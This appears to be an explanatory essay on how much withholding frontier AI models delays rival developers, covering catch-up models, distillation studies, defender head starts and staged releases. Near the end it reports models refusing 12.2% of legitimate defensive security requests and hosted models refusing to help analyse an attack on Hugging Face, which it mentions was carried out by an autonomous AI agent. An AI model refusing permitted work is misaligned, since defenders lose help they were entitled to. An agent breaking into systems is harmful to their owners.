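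OpenAI and Anthropic both measure danger against a fixed point in the past, so a competitor's release doesn't change what counts as dangerous. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates are a sensible protection against small increases in risk that compound over successive releases. But they apply only to how danger is measured, so a company can still decide that a model is dangerous and release it with weaker safeguards because a competitor has done something worse.

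GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release OpenAI's clause was written for, if OpenAI considers its hacking ability High. Yet four days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI announced stricter safeguards. The reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* include early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that the framework was being rewritten. A competitor's release evidently does not always lead to weaker safeguards, even where the rules allow them.

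Mistaken forecasts also affect the two triggers differently. OpenAI's clause applies only after a release, so a false belief about rivals' plans should not activate it. Anthropic's promise depends on the company's estimate of its lead, which is much harder to judge. Anthropic could drop the promise while it still has time to make a model safer if it underestimates the lead, or delay for a benefit that a rival is about to remove if it overestimates it. In April 2026 Graham expected similar models in six to 18 months, when OpenAI was apparently already finishing one.

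## How to estimate what withholding access would change

A developer considering withholding a model needs to know how much this would delay its rivals in reaching the same capability. Researchers cannot observe this delay, but they can estimate it using a simple model of how followers catch up and several kinds of study. Every kind of study can give misleading results.

### What to estimate

For a named follower and a named capability, the effect of withholding access is

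effect = E(arrival date without access) − E(arrival date with access),

where E stands for the expected value, or the average over all the ways events might turn out. This is W − R with averages in place of exact dates, since nobody knows either date in advance.

An estimate needs an exact question, because "How much would withholding Fable 5 have slowed China down?" has no single answer. A better question is how much later Z.ai would have published an open-weight model that scores 50% on ExploitBench if Anthropic had limited Fable 5 to vetted partners for a year and OpenAI had released its own models as it did. The assumption about OpenAI may matter most, because Z.ai could switch to training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

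If the follower might never arrive, the average arrival date is not meaningful. It is better to compare the chances of arrival by a fixed date, such as one year after the leader's launch.

### A model of competing routes

The simplest version of Commey's model gives each route a constant yearly rate λ. In any short period dt, the chance that the route delivers the capability is λ × dt, so the chance that it has delivered nothing after t years is e^(−λt). If the routes are independent, the chance that none has delivered is the product of these terms, e^(−St), where S is the sum of the rates. The average wait is the area under that curve:

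average wait = 1 / S.

Suppose a capability spreads through independent work at a rate of 0.9 a year, through distillation at 0.5, and through leaks such as theft or departing staff at 0.2. These rates are invented. They add up to 1.6 a year, so the average wait is 0.625 years, or 7.5 months. Closing off distillation lowers the total to 1.1 and raises the average wait to 10.9 months, a delay of 3.4 months.

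| Invented case | Wait with distillation | Wait without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent work at 0.9 | 7.5 months | 10.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Independent work at 4.0 | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 0.3 months |
| Independent work rises from 0.9 to 1.1 when distillation ends | 7.5 months | 9.2 months | 1.7 months |

In the first case, both rival claims are partly right, because the capability arrives regardless but access brings it forward by more than three months on average. Distillation would have delivered it first in 31% of cases (0.5/1.6), and without distillation the follower in those cases waits another 10.9 months on average for a different route. In the other 69%, closing off distillation changes nothing, so the average delay across all cases is 31% of 10.9 months, or 3.4 months. Withholding access also lowers the chance of arrival within a year from 80% to 67%.

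In the second case, withholding access delays the follower by only about nine days, so people who say that capabilities arrive regardless are right for most practical purposes. Distillation is as productive as before, but the follower's own research is so fast that distillation saves it little time.

The third case accounts for the follower's response. A company that loses access to the model it was learning from may move staff and chips into its own research, which in this case halves the delay from withholding. Access still speeds up the spread, but an analyst who ignored the response would estimate twice the real delay.

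Commey's model gives a reason to expect a partial response. The follower chooses the amount of effort e at which a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth:

c × e = v × k / (b + k × e + ρ)².

Here v is the value of having the capability, k is how much each unit of effort raises the arrival rate, b is the rate without any extra effort, ρ is the rate at which the follower discounts the future, and c sets how quickly the cost of effort rises. Closing a route lowers b, which makes the right-hand side larger, so the follower tries harder. But the total rate, b + k × e, must still fall. If it stayed the same, the right-hand side would be unchanged while the left-hand side grew with the extra effort, and the two sides would no longer be equal. A follower that behaves this way therefore makes up only part of the loss. A real company might respond more strongly if it had neglected its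 own research because a teacher model was cheap.

In this model, the lag alone is not enough to estimate how much withholding access would delay a follower. A wait of 7.5 months means the rates of all the routes add up to 1.6 per year, but it doesn't determine how much each route contributes. Closing off distillation would delay the follower by half a month if it accounts for 0.1 of that total, but by more than nine years if it accounts for 1.5.

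### Where the simple model breaks down

In this model, any one route is enough, but in practice a follower may need several things at once. Commey points out that parallel tasks are complete only when the slowest one is, while the times of consecutive tasks add up.

Suppose a follower needs nine months for pretraining, and preparing data for post-training takes four months with a teacher model and seven without. If the follower does both at the same time, it finishes in nine months either way, so the teacher saves no time. If it prepares the data only after pretraining, it needs 13 months with the teacher and 16 without, so the teacher saves three months. The value of access therefore depends on whether the follower has to wait for the data.

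A constant rate also implies that a team that has worked for a year is no closer to success than one that started today. That is a reasonable assumption if the team is searching for an unknown trick, but a poor one if it is partway through a training run with a planned end date.

The routes are also not independent, because a shortage of chips would slow both the follower's own experiments and the training of a distilled model. If a shortage halved all three rates in the first case, closing off distillation would delay the follower by 6.8 months instead of 3.4. Restricting access can therefore delay a follower more when it is already short of computing power.

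Nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that an analysis of release would need, starting with how long well-resourced actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route. Researchers have to estimate these quantities indirectly.

### Training the same model with and without a teacher

Researchers can train two copies of the same base model, giving only one of them a teacher model's answers. This experiment requires computing power and a student model similar to the ones followers use, and its result depends heavily on what the other copy is trained on instead.

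*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untuned model scored 1.0%, a copy trained only on questions and answers scored 11.3%, and a copy trained on Claude's reasoning scored 16.3%. Claude's reasoning added 15 points compared with no training and five compared with training on questions and answers. A Gemini model's reasoning added 11 points by the first comparison and less than one by the second. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the choice of baseline hardly mattered, because the models without a teacher's reasoning scored below 4% and those with it scored above 50%.

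To estimate the effect of withholding access, researchers can train one copy of the follower's model on the frontier model's outputs and a second copy on whatever the follower would have used instead. That might be outputs from the best open-weight teacher, or filtered answers from the follower's own model. The total cost should be the same for both copies. An untuned model is almost never the right comparison.

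Both copies should also go through the rest of training, because an early advantage from the teacher's answers may shrink during reinforcement learning. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, so an experiment with a single famous teacher could miss much of the benefit.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most student models scored higher after distillation than before, but distillation did little for three of the reasoning tasks, and a stronger teacher did not reliably help on those. An average over many tasks would depend on how many tasks like these the researchers included.

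The last step is to convert points into months. If a teacher model adds six points to the follower's score and the follower's own research adds two points a month, access saves about three months. This estimate works only if progress is fairly steady. Near the top of a test, the last six points may take a year to gain, or may not matter in practice.

### Before and after a change in access

Anthropic improved its detection of distillation in June 2026, so researchers could compare how fast Chinese developers advanced before and after. This comparison would include the effects of everything those developers did in response, which a laboratory experiment leaves out. It requires a clear date for the change, the same tests throughout, and many model releases before and after that date.

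The tests often change. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its general index, adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private tests. Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the previous version and dropped markedly on the new one, where the highest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12th. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer. But anyone who compared September's ranking with November's would see a sudden fall just as access was getting harder, and might wrongly attribute the fall to reduced access.

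Other shocks arrive at the same time as a loss of access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls, a changing supply of chips and the crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese laboratories. The usual remedy is a comparison group. Suppose the lag of followers who lose access grows from six months to nine, while the lag of followers who keep it grows from five to six and a half. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves a month and a half that the restriction might explain. But the developers most likely to lose access to American models also face limits on chips, so comparing them with European developers, for example, would mix the effect of losing access with the effect of the chip limits.

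Comparing developers that lost access with those that kept it also assumes that the two groups do not affect each other. If a follower that still has access publishes its weights, followers without access can train on them, and the study will understate what would happen if everyone lost access. If customers and investors move to the companies that kept access, those companies will speed up, and the study will overstate it. Statisticians call this problem interference, and it is severe in AI because developers watch, copy, hire from and compete with one another.

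Followers may also act before a restriction takes effect. A company that expects to lose access to a frontier model next month has a reason to collect more of the model's answers for training this month. The company's next model may then show no harm from the restriction. The harm may appear a year later, when researchers have stopped looking or attribute it to something else.

A trend can mislead even when the data are good. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American policy group SCSP, charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap shrinks from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grows to about nine by November 2025. American agencies say the large distillation campaigns began by late 2024. The gap therefore grew after the campaigns had begun, but it would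 be absurd to conclude that distillation set Chinese developers back. SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate gains due to distillation from those due to Chinese engineering.

Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that an unofficial score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is some evidence against a sudden large gain from a new teacher model. It doesn't rule out a steady gain from older teachers, because the earlier models that define the trend may also have been trained on the outputs of American models.

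There have also been too few releases to estimate the effect precisely. If arrival times varied as widely as they do in the simple model, researchers would need about 110 independent arrivals before the change and 110 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 7.5 to 10.9 months. Real arrival times may vary less, but there are only a handful of serious followers, and their successes are not independent.

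### Skills that filters block and skills they leave open

Filters let researchers compare two skills within a single follower. If a hosted model answers ordinary programming questions but refuses to build exploits, a developer that distils it should fall further behind on exploits than on programming. The effect of withholding access can be estimated as the developer's lag on exploits minus its lag on programming. Since the developer has the same chips, staff and money for both skills, a shock that affects the whole company should largely cancel out.

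The two skills must be about equally hard to learn without a teacher and equally important to the follower. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is hard to interpret because hacking may meet neither condition. Moonshot may have put little effort into it, and long attacks also test planning.

It would help to measure the same two lags from before the filters existed. Suppose a follower is now nine months behind on exploits and five on programming, a difference of four months. If it was already eight and five months behind before the leader blocked anything, the filters could account for only one month of that difference.

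A leading developer could run a stronger version of this test by choosing the blocked skills at random. It might list 40 narrow, harmless skills, refuse to help with 20 of them for three months, and then test followers' next models on all 40. Random choice would remove any systematic difference in difficulty or importance between the blocked and unblocked skills. Paying customers would object, though, and the result might not apply to dangerous skills, which followers may value differently.

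Even a perfect comparison of this kind measures the effect of a filter, not of withholding the whole model. A follower can still learn general reasoning from the open subjects and use it on the blocked ones, which it couldn't do if the leader kept the model to itself.

### Histories of how followers caught up

Case histories compare how quickly different followers reproduced a result, given what each knew and could use. A historian can use interviews or internal records to find out when a project began and what delayed it, as Cottier did for GPT-3. Ideally, some of the followers had little or no access to the original model.

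Cloutier and colleagues compared whole generations of models and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. They describe followers identifying, reverse-engineering and replicating the leader's advances, using distillation among other methods. This account is plausible, but the number of developers and their budgets also grew from one generation to the next. A few generations are not enough to tell these causes apart.

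A less obvious error is to leave out capabilities that followers have not yet matched, which makes the average delay look too short. Suppose leaders demonstrate five capabilities, followers match three of them after four, six and eight months, and nobody has matched the other two after 12 months. Averaging the three successes gives six months, but the true average is at least 8.4 months because the last two will take more than 12 months each. Histories of famous reproductions tend to make this mistake because they cover only capabilities that have been reproduced.

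Random variation in test scores also distorts the dates. *How far behind are open models?* describes a "winner's curse," in which the first model to pass a threshold is likely to have had a lucky score. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the closed group has more chances of an early lucky pass, which can make the measured lag too long.

Selective reporting can bias the evidence in several directions. Researchers are more likely to publish a distillation method that worked than one that failed, which probably affects the 300 or so Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for its AsiaOne article. Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A writer could use the same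 announcement to argue that Moonshot had caught up or that it had not.

Simply comparing withheld models with released ones would also make withholding look more effective than it is. Leaders tend to withhold the models they believe are furthest ahead, and followers would need longer to match those even if they were released.

### Forecasts that someone checks later

Before a developer decides whether to release a model, forecasters can estimate when other models would match it with and without release. For example, each forecaster could give the probability that an open-weight model will match it within six months in each case. The forecasts need a precise test for what counts as a match and a date for checking the result.

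A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Scores over many questions show whose probabilities are trustworthy.

Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, however. If the developer releases the model, nobody learns whether the forecast for withholding was right. A good record on checkable forecasts is only weak evidence for the others, because a forecaster may predict release dates well without knowing what causes them.

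All of the forecasts must also be recorded in advance. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an essay on an online forum, lists confident statements that China would not matter in AI and a smaller number of better predictions. The confident statements are evidence that some people were overconfident. But the writer chose the examples after the outcome was known, so they cannot show how well forecasters did on average.

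### Whether anyone has measured the effect

In May 2026 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, said he knew of no good quantitative analysis of how distillation affects the gap. He was responding to Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trailed by four months. A month earlier, Epoch AI had tentatively guessed that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, but it had not converted that guess into months.

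Estimates since then have mostly been rough judgements. After K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech shared an estimate of how much various factors had contributed to it. *America First*, by mtslive, builds on that estimate to argue that slowing American releases might slow Chinese progress too, but calls the argument speculation without much empirical basis. It also proposes a new statistic, the proportion of each foreign model that derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

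The share of a model's ability that came from a teacher would be hard to define, because the causes of that ability interact. For example, a base model might score 30, rising to 40 with a teacher's answers alone, 50 with reinforcement learning alone, and 70 with both. The teacher then contributes 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Neither number is the teacher's true share, and neither measures how long the follower would be delayed without access. The effect of withholding access avoids this problem, because it depends only on what the follower would have done without the teacher.

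Mowshowitz's discussion of K3 comes closer to a figure in months. He relays an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3 was about eight months behind the frontier, based largely on the quality of its pretraining. His own median guess for the model as a whole is six months. He believes post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. The time distillation saved could well be less than this two-month difference, because Moonshot did much of the post-training itself and would have done more without Claude. It could also be more, if American models helped with the pretraining data.

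In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap between Chinese and American models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, staff and data and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, the use of American models as tools, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and returning researchers. Withholding models would mainly cut off the first two, so an estimate of the whole American part would overstate the effect of withholding access. They single out distillation because they think its influence is plausibly significant and the problem is fairly easy to fix.

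The size of the gap between American and Chinese companies is a separate question from when a capability arrives. If American companies slowed down by six months and Chinese companies, having less to learn from, also slowed down by six months, the gap would stay the same, but the capability would reach both countries six months later.

### From a delay to marginal risk

Analysts can also use an estimated delay to judge how much danger a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, which Commey summarises, that people should measure the risk of an open model against its substitutes. They attributed both the benefits and the harms of open models to the freedom to customise them and the difficulty of monitoring their use. The comparison with substitutes applies equally to hosted models.

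In the simplest case, a release adds harm only until a substitute would have arrived:

marginal harm = harm per month × months by which release brings the capability forward.

If misuse of a capability would cause two serious incidents a month, a release that makes the capability available 3.4 months earlier adds about seven incidents, while one that makes it available 0.3 months earlier adds fewer than one. The formula assumes that each month is equally harmful. If defenders would have used the extra time to prepare, the early months are more harmful than the later ones, and the release adds more harm than this estimate.

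The estimated effect of withholding a model depends on what counts as already available. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% at first, and each of ten releases adds 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer who compares each model with the one before it, and objects only to increases above 0.5 points, will approve all ten because the baseline rises with each release, and the chance will reach 2.1%. A reviewer with the same limit who always compares with the original 0.1% will object to the third release, which brings the total increase to 0.6 points.

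These margins may not stay small either. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, wrote after K3's launch that open models of that strength probably make the world "a bit more dangerous", though not enough for people to notice. He added that at some point they would notice. In a hypothetical attack with ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes 0.1% of its attempts. At 60% per step it completes 0.6%, at 70% it completes 2.8%, at 80% it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. If each new model improves by ten points per step, the last raises the completion rate by almost 50 times as much as the first. A reviewer who extrapolated from the early margins would greatly underestimate the later ones.

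## Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a model delays only people who would have used it and have no adequate substitute. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, then releases it to the public a year later. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the model or build something comparable within a month, while a hospital's two-person IT team might have to wait the full year.

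The reverse can also happen. The hospital may be protected from the start because its software supplier had early access, while a small-time criminal cannot use the model until it is released to the public. Whether a delay protects anyone depends on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes for the model, and on what each can do with the capability.

### Older debates about disclosure

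Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Much depends on whether someone would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from other attackers, which they call counterfactual possession. The answer also depends on whether people can apply what they read. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

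The form of release determines who is in that zone. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. Hosted access requires even less skill and equipment, so it probably puts many more people in that zone, including many defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state may well have researchers who could reproduce the work, but many other attackers do not. They also think researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

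Defenders benefit only if a fix exists and can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps security less in AI than in software. Their argument has less force for models that find software flaws, because defenders can often patch those flaws.

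Defenders sometimes need only a warning. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not affect the post-quantum standards the US government has already published. Organisations can switch to those standards without knowing how the attacks work, so keeping the methods secret does little to hold them back. But a hospital that wants to find unknown flaws in its own software needs the capability itself.

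Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. The length of this period affects how quickly and how well the maker works. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough to keep the maker under pressure. A 90-day deadline became the industry norm.

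Such a deadline protects users if attackers do not find the flaw independently in that time and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. A developer that gives defenders early access to a model relies on similar conditions. But the software's maker can usually fix a single flaw alone, whereas a capable model may expose flaws in software that thousands of organisations maintain.

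### Four policies for one model

Commey built a mathematical model of the choice facing a laboratory that has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defence. In the mathematical model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, look for a substitute if they cannot use the AI model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse it only if access is easy. Defenders are numerous and varied, and include many independent software maintainers. Commey ranks four policies by their effect on society rather than by the laboratory's profit.

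| Policy | Assumed reach among defenders | Assumed yearly benefit, apart from security | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.08 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 0.48 until release | 0.17 until release | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.00 | 0.34 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restriction | 1.00 | 0.40 | 6.8% |

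The reach and benefit figures are Commey's illustrative starting values, in arbitrary units. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control.

While the laboratory restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate s, and defenders at a rate d. Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes, as in the earlier model of a follower's delay. Commey starts with illustrative rates of s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, which give an average wait of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

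### When restriction favours attackers

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time for which each has the capability and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, a moment t years from now has the weight e^(−ρt). Someone who obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has a discounted total of

∫ from T to ∞ of e^(−ρt) dt = e^(−ρT) / ρ.

If substitutes arrive at a constant rate λ, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ / (λ + ρ). The average discounted time with the capability is therefore λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), and the adversaries' advantage over defenders is

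(1/ρ) × [s / (s + ρ) − d / (d + ρ)].

The fraction x / (x + ρ) increases with x, so the advantage is positive exactly when s is greater than d. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, anyone who had the model from the start would have 2.86 discounted years of use. Under restriction, adversaries have 2.09 and defenders 1.90. Restriction therefore delays both groups, but defenders lose more discounted years of use (0.95) than adversaries do (0.77).

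At the same rates, the chance that a group still has no substitute after one year is e^(−s), or 39%, for adversaries and e^(−d), or 50%, for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, an immediate release therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability at that point. It adds more to the adversaries' when defenders are the faster group to get a substitute. With s = 0.2 and d = 1.5, for example, the chance of still having no substitute is 82% for adversaries and 22% for defenders.

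None of this shows that release is better. Opportunistic adversaries may have no substitute for the model, in which case release gives them nearly its full capability. Attackers may also gain much more from the model than defenders do. In a simplified version of Commey's model, the case for open weights always gets stronger as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, because restriction then prevents less. But if opportunistic misuse or permanent losses are large enough, controlled access remains better no matter how quickly those adversaries find substitutes.

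### The chance of a real head start

Giving selected defenders the model first creates a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying their protection, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish at about time u is proportional to m × e^(−mu), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute then is e^(−su). Adding up the product over the whole window gives

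chance of a head start = m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

In Commey's example with slow defenders (m = 0.5) and fast adversaries (s = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Doubling the window to two years leaves the chance at 11%, because the race is usually over within months. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance to 20%. With Commey's starting values of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time and a three-month window 42%.

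The formula describes one typical defender. If 100 hospitals each have a 70% chance of being protected in time, 70 will be on average. That helps a good deal if attackers choose targets at random, but much less if they can search for the 30 that are still exposed.

Landolt and colleagues give a reason why defenders may need a head start even when both sides could get the model on the same day. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, whereas a defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the chance of completing each step in a week with different models. For a single flaw, those estimates imply these average times:

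| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but doubles the attacker's lead, from about one and a half weeks to three. Giving it to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. When Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with different plausible estimates, early access for defenders was the best policy in 80–95% of the runs for each new model. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best early-access window was 24 weeks, although this depends on an assumed cost of delay.

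They make the very favourable assumption that their adversary cannot obtain a substitute during the window. At Commey's starting rate of 0.95, an adversary would have a 35% chance of finding one within 24 weeks, and at a rate of 4 the chance would be 84%. A 24-week window starting with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights more than three weeks before that, though GLM-5.3 may not have been an equal substitute.

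### Which policy comes out best

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and then publish its weights with safeguards. Publishing the weights with safeguards immediately is a close second. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs together across 2,048 settings. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy most often, in 43.6% of settings, but every policy was best in at least one.

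These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of the settings and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. When he narrowed them, controlled access was best in only 7.7%. Many of the leads were also slight. Early access for defenders was best in 642 of the original settings, but its lead was negligible in 118 of those.

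Of the three factors, the speed at which adversaries find substitutes mattered least. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of the settings in the slowest quarter of that range and 12.9% in the fastest. The assumed benefits of the more open policies mattered more. Controlled access came out ahead in 31.5% of the settings where those benefits were smallest and 6.5% where they were largest. Opportunistic misuse mattered most. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of the settings where misuse was low and 38.2% where it was high.

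Someone who thinks openness brings large benefits will therefore tend to get simulation results that favour open weights, even if restriction would delay attackers considerably. The simulation helps show which disagreements matter, but it is weak evidence for any one policy.

### From open weights to hosted access

Commey's paper compares controlled access with open weights, but none of its four policies is a permanent hosted service that anyone can join, such as the one through which Anthropic sold Fable 5. A public service reaches far more defenders than controlled access does, but the developer can still filter requests and withdraw the model. Neither the 43.6% share for open weights nor the 18.3% share for controlled access is therefore evidence for or against public hosted access.

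The result about attackers' advantage does carry over to a skill that a hosted service blocks, because it concerns only the period in which people cannot use the model. If attackers find another way to build exploits sooner than defenders do, the service's filter holds defenders back for longer than attackers.

The head-start formula also applies to a hosted service, with t as the time until the service opens. But defenders can keep their head start after a filtered service opens, because attackers still have to get past the filters. Suppose selected defenders have had the unfiltered model for three months when the public service opens, and attackers then find a way past its filters at a hypothetical rate of 1 a year. With m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, defenders finish before attackers have the capability in 66% of cases. If the developer had instead published the weights after three months, the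 figure would have been 42%.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove safeguards from open weights, so releasing the weights gives them the full capability at once. This assumption does not carry over to a hosted service, where they still have to get past the provider's filters and monitoring.

His penalty for permanent loss would also be smaller, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model. It would not be zero, because a rival that has distilled the model could publish its own weights.

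Hosted access may be more useful to a small organisation than open weights, even though it lacks the auditing and privacy that Commey credits to them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A hospital could legally download the weights and still be unable to use them, but it could have used the hosted version on the day Moonshot announced the model.

### How far the assumptions hold

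Assuming a constant rate may make the race between adversaries and defenders look more random than it is. With m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, defenders need 4.8 months on average and adversaries need 12.6. If both groups always took exactly that long, a one-year window would succeed every time instead of 70% of the time. With fixed times, the same window would never succeed in Commey's slow-defender example, where defenders need two years and adversaries need three months. When the steps and their lengths are well known, a project plan would be a better guide than the formula.

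The shrinking lag that AISI measured for open models in hacking suggests that the rates also change over time. A lag between models is not the same as the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, but if the two were equal, s would have risen from 1.5 in 2025 to about 2.2 in mid-2026. These values use lags of eight months and five and a half months, the middle of each measured range. With m = 2.5, the chance of a head start in a one-year window would have fallen from 61% to 53%, so a developer that planned its window on the previous year's figures would have overestimated that chance.

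The assumption that adversaries and defenders get substitutes independently is even less plausible, because one open-weight release gives both groups a substitute on the same day. Suppose such releases arrive at a rate of 0.6 a year, and private routes such as theft add 0.35 for adversaries and 0.10 for defenders. The totals are still 0.95 and 0.70, so the adversaries' average advantage is still 0.18 discounted years. But the time during which only adversaries have the capability falls from 0.45 discounted years to 0.24. Commey assumes that a wide gap in capability does disproportionate harm, so treating the groups as independent makes restriction look worse than it is.

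Applying the same invented numbers to Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field gives a mixed result. If every developer stopped publishing comparable weights, only the private routes would remain. Adversaries would then wait 2.9 years on average instead of 1.05, but defenders without access would wait ten years, and the adversaries' advantage would grow from 0.18 to 0.79 discounted years. Developers who all restricted their models would therefore have much more reason to give defenders access.

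Defenders' patches can also help attackers. Landolt and colleagues note that attackers once needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit and now need hours. Organisations take about 63 days on average to install a fix. If they install it at a steady rate, two thirds of systems are still exposed three weeks after the patch ships. The head-start formula is therefore too optimistic if m measures how quickly defenders ship patches rather than how quickly users install them.

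Access is usually partial, especially on a hosted service. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack. The models refused more often when students explained that they were authorised, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. Newer models may behave differently, but defenders and attackers still often need to ask the same questions.

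Professionals have faced the same obstacle. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Commey, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A hospital under attack might not have had a substitute model or staff with the skill to run one.

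Providers can reduce this problem by verifying defenders and relaxing the filters for them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes one such programme, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company planned to extend to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These programmes most easily reach organisations that already have security staff. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access than attackers, treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate group. These organisations may take the longest to get a substitute, and an account will not help them much if nobody there has time to use it.

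## What staged releases have bought in practice

OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview in 2026. In all three cases, someone else had a comparable model, at least by some measures, before the final stage of the release. The delays were therefore short, and their value depends largely on how people used the time.

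### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write fairly convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the risks first. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count.

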